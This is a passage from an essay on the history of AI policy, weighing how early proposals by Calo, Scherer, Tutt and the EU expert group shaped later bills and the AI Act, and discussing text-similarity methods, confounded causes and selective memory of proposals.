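A proposal can come true without having influenced anyone. One way to find a link between a proposal and later bills is to look for shared wording. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) used software to compare 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with model bills. They found that the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 was very similar to a text by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and that a handful of other bills each year also resembled that text.

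Bills resembling model legislation from the software company Workday became much less common in 2025. That could mean the company's influence had declined, but the data cover only the first months of that year.

This method works well for bills that copy other bills. It is much less useful for the early proposals because Ryan Calo, Matthew Scherer and Andrew Tutt wrote articles, and a legislator can use an article's idea without copying its wording.

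The best-documented influence from the early period is that of the European Commission's expert group on the AI Act. The group's seven requirements shaped the Commission's 2020 white paper, and the Act made several of them, such as human oversight and transparency, mandatory for high-risk systems. The Act's preamble cites the group's guidelines and lists all seven as principles.

The same institution commissioned the guidelines and proposed the law, and it published a document at each step. These documents prove that the guidelines influenced the Act's content, but not that the Act exists because of them. Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation for her own political reasons, and European product law already required documentation and risk assessment. The EU would probably have passed an AI law without the expert group, though perhaps with different headings.

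Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act of December 2026 resembles Tutt's proposal but has no proven connection to it. Schiff could have got the idea of prior approval from Gary Marcus's Senate testimony, from drug law itself, or from the many people who have since compared AI with drugs.

A more basic problem is that there are only ten families of proposals, while six explanations that can each be true or false of a proposal give 64 possible combinations. Several causes also tend to occur together. A pause in AI research would have been expensive, hard to measure and risky for any country that stopped alone, and there was no agency to run it. Its failure fits all four explanations, so it cannot show which one mattered. Calo's commission and the AI Act are more informative because cost and fit with existing institutions point to opposite outcomes in each case. Calo's commission would have been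 cheap but needed a new institution, and it failed. The AI Act passed despite being expensive, and it could use an existing system. These two cases are limited evidence that fit mattered more than cost.

People also remember proposals selectively. Suppose writers made 100 proposals between 2014 and 2018 and ten succeeded. If historians remember nine of the ten successes but only nine of the 90 failures, half of the remembered proposals will have succeeded, although the real success rate was 10%. The early proposals that people still discuss are mostly by well-known authors or resemble something that happened later, and nobody has a complete list of the rest.
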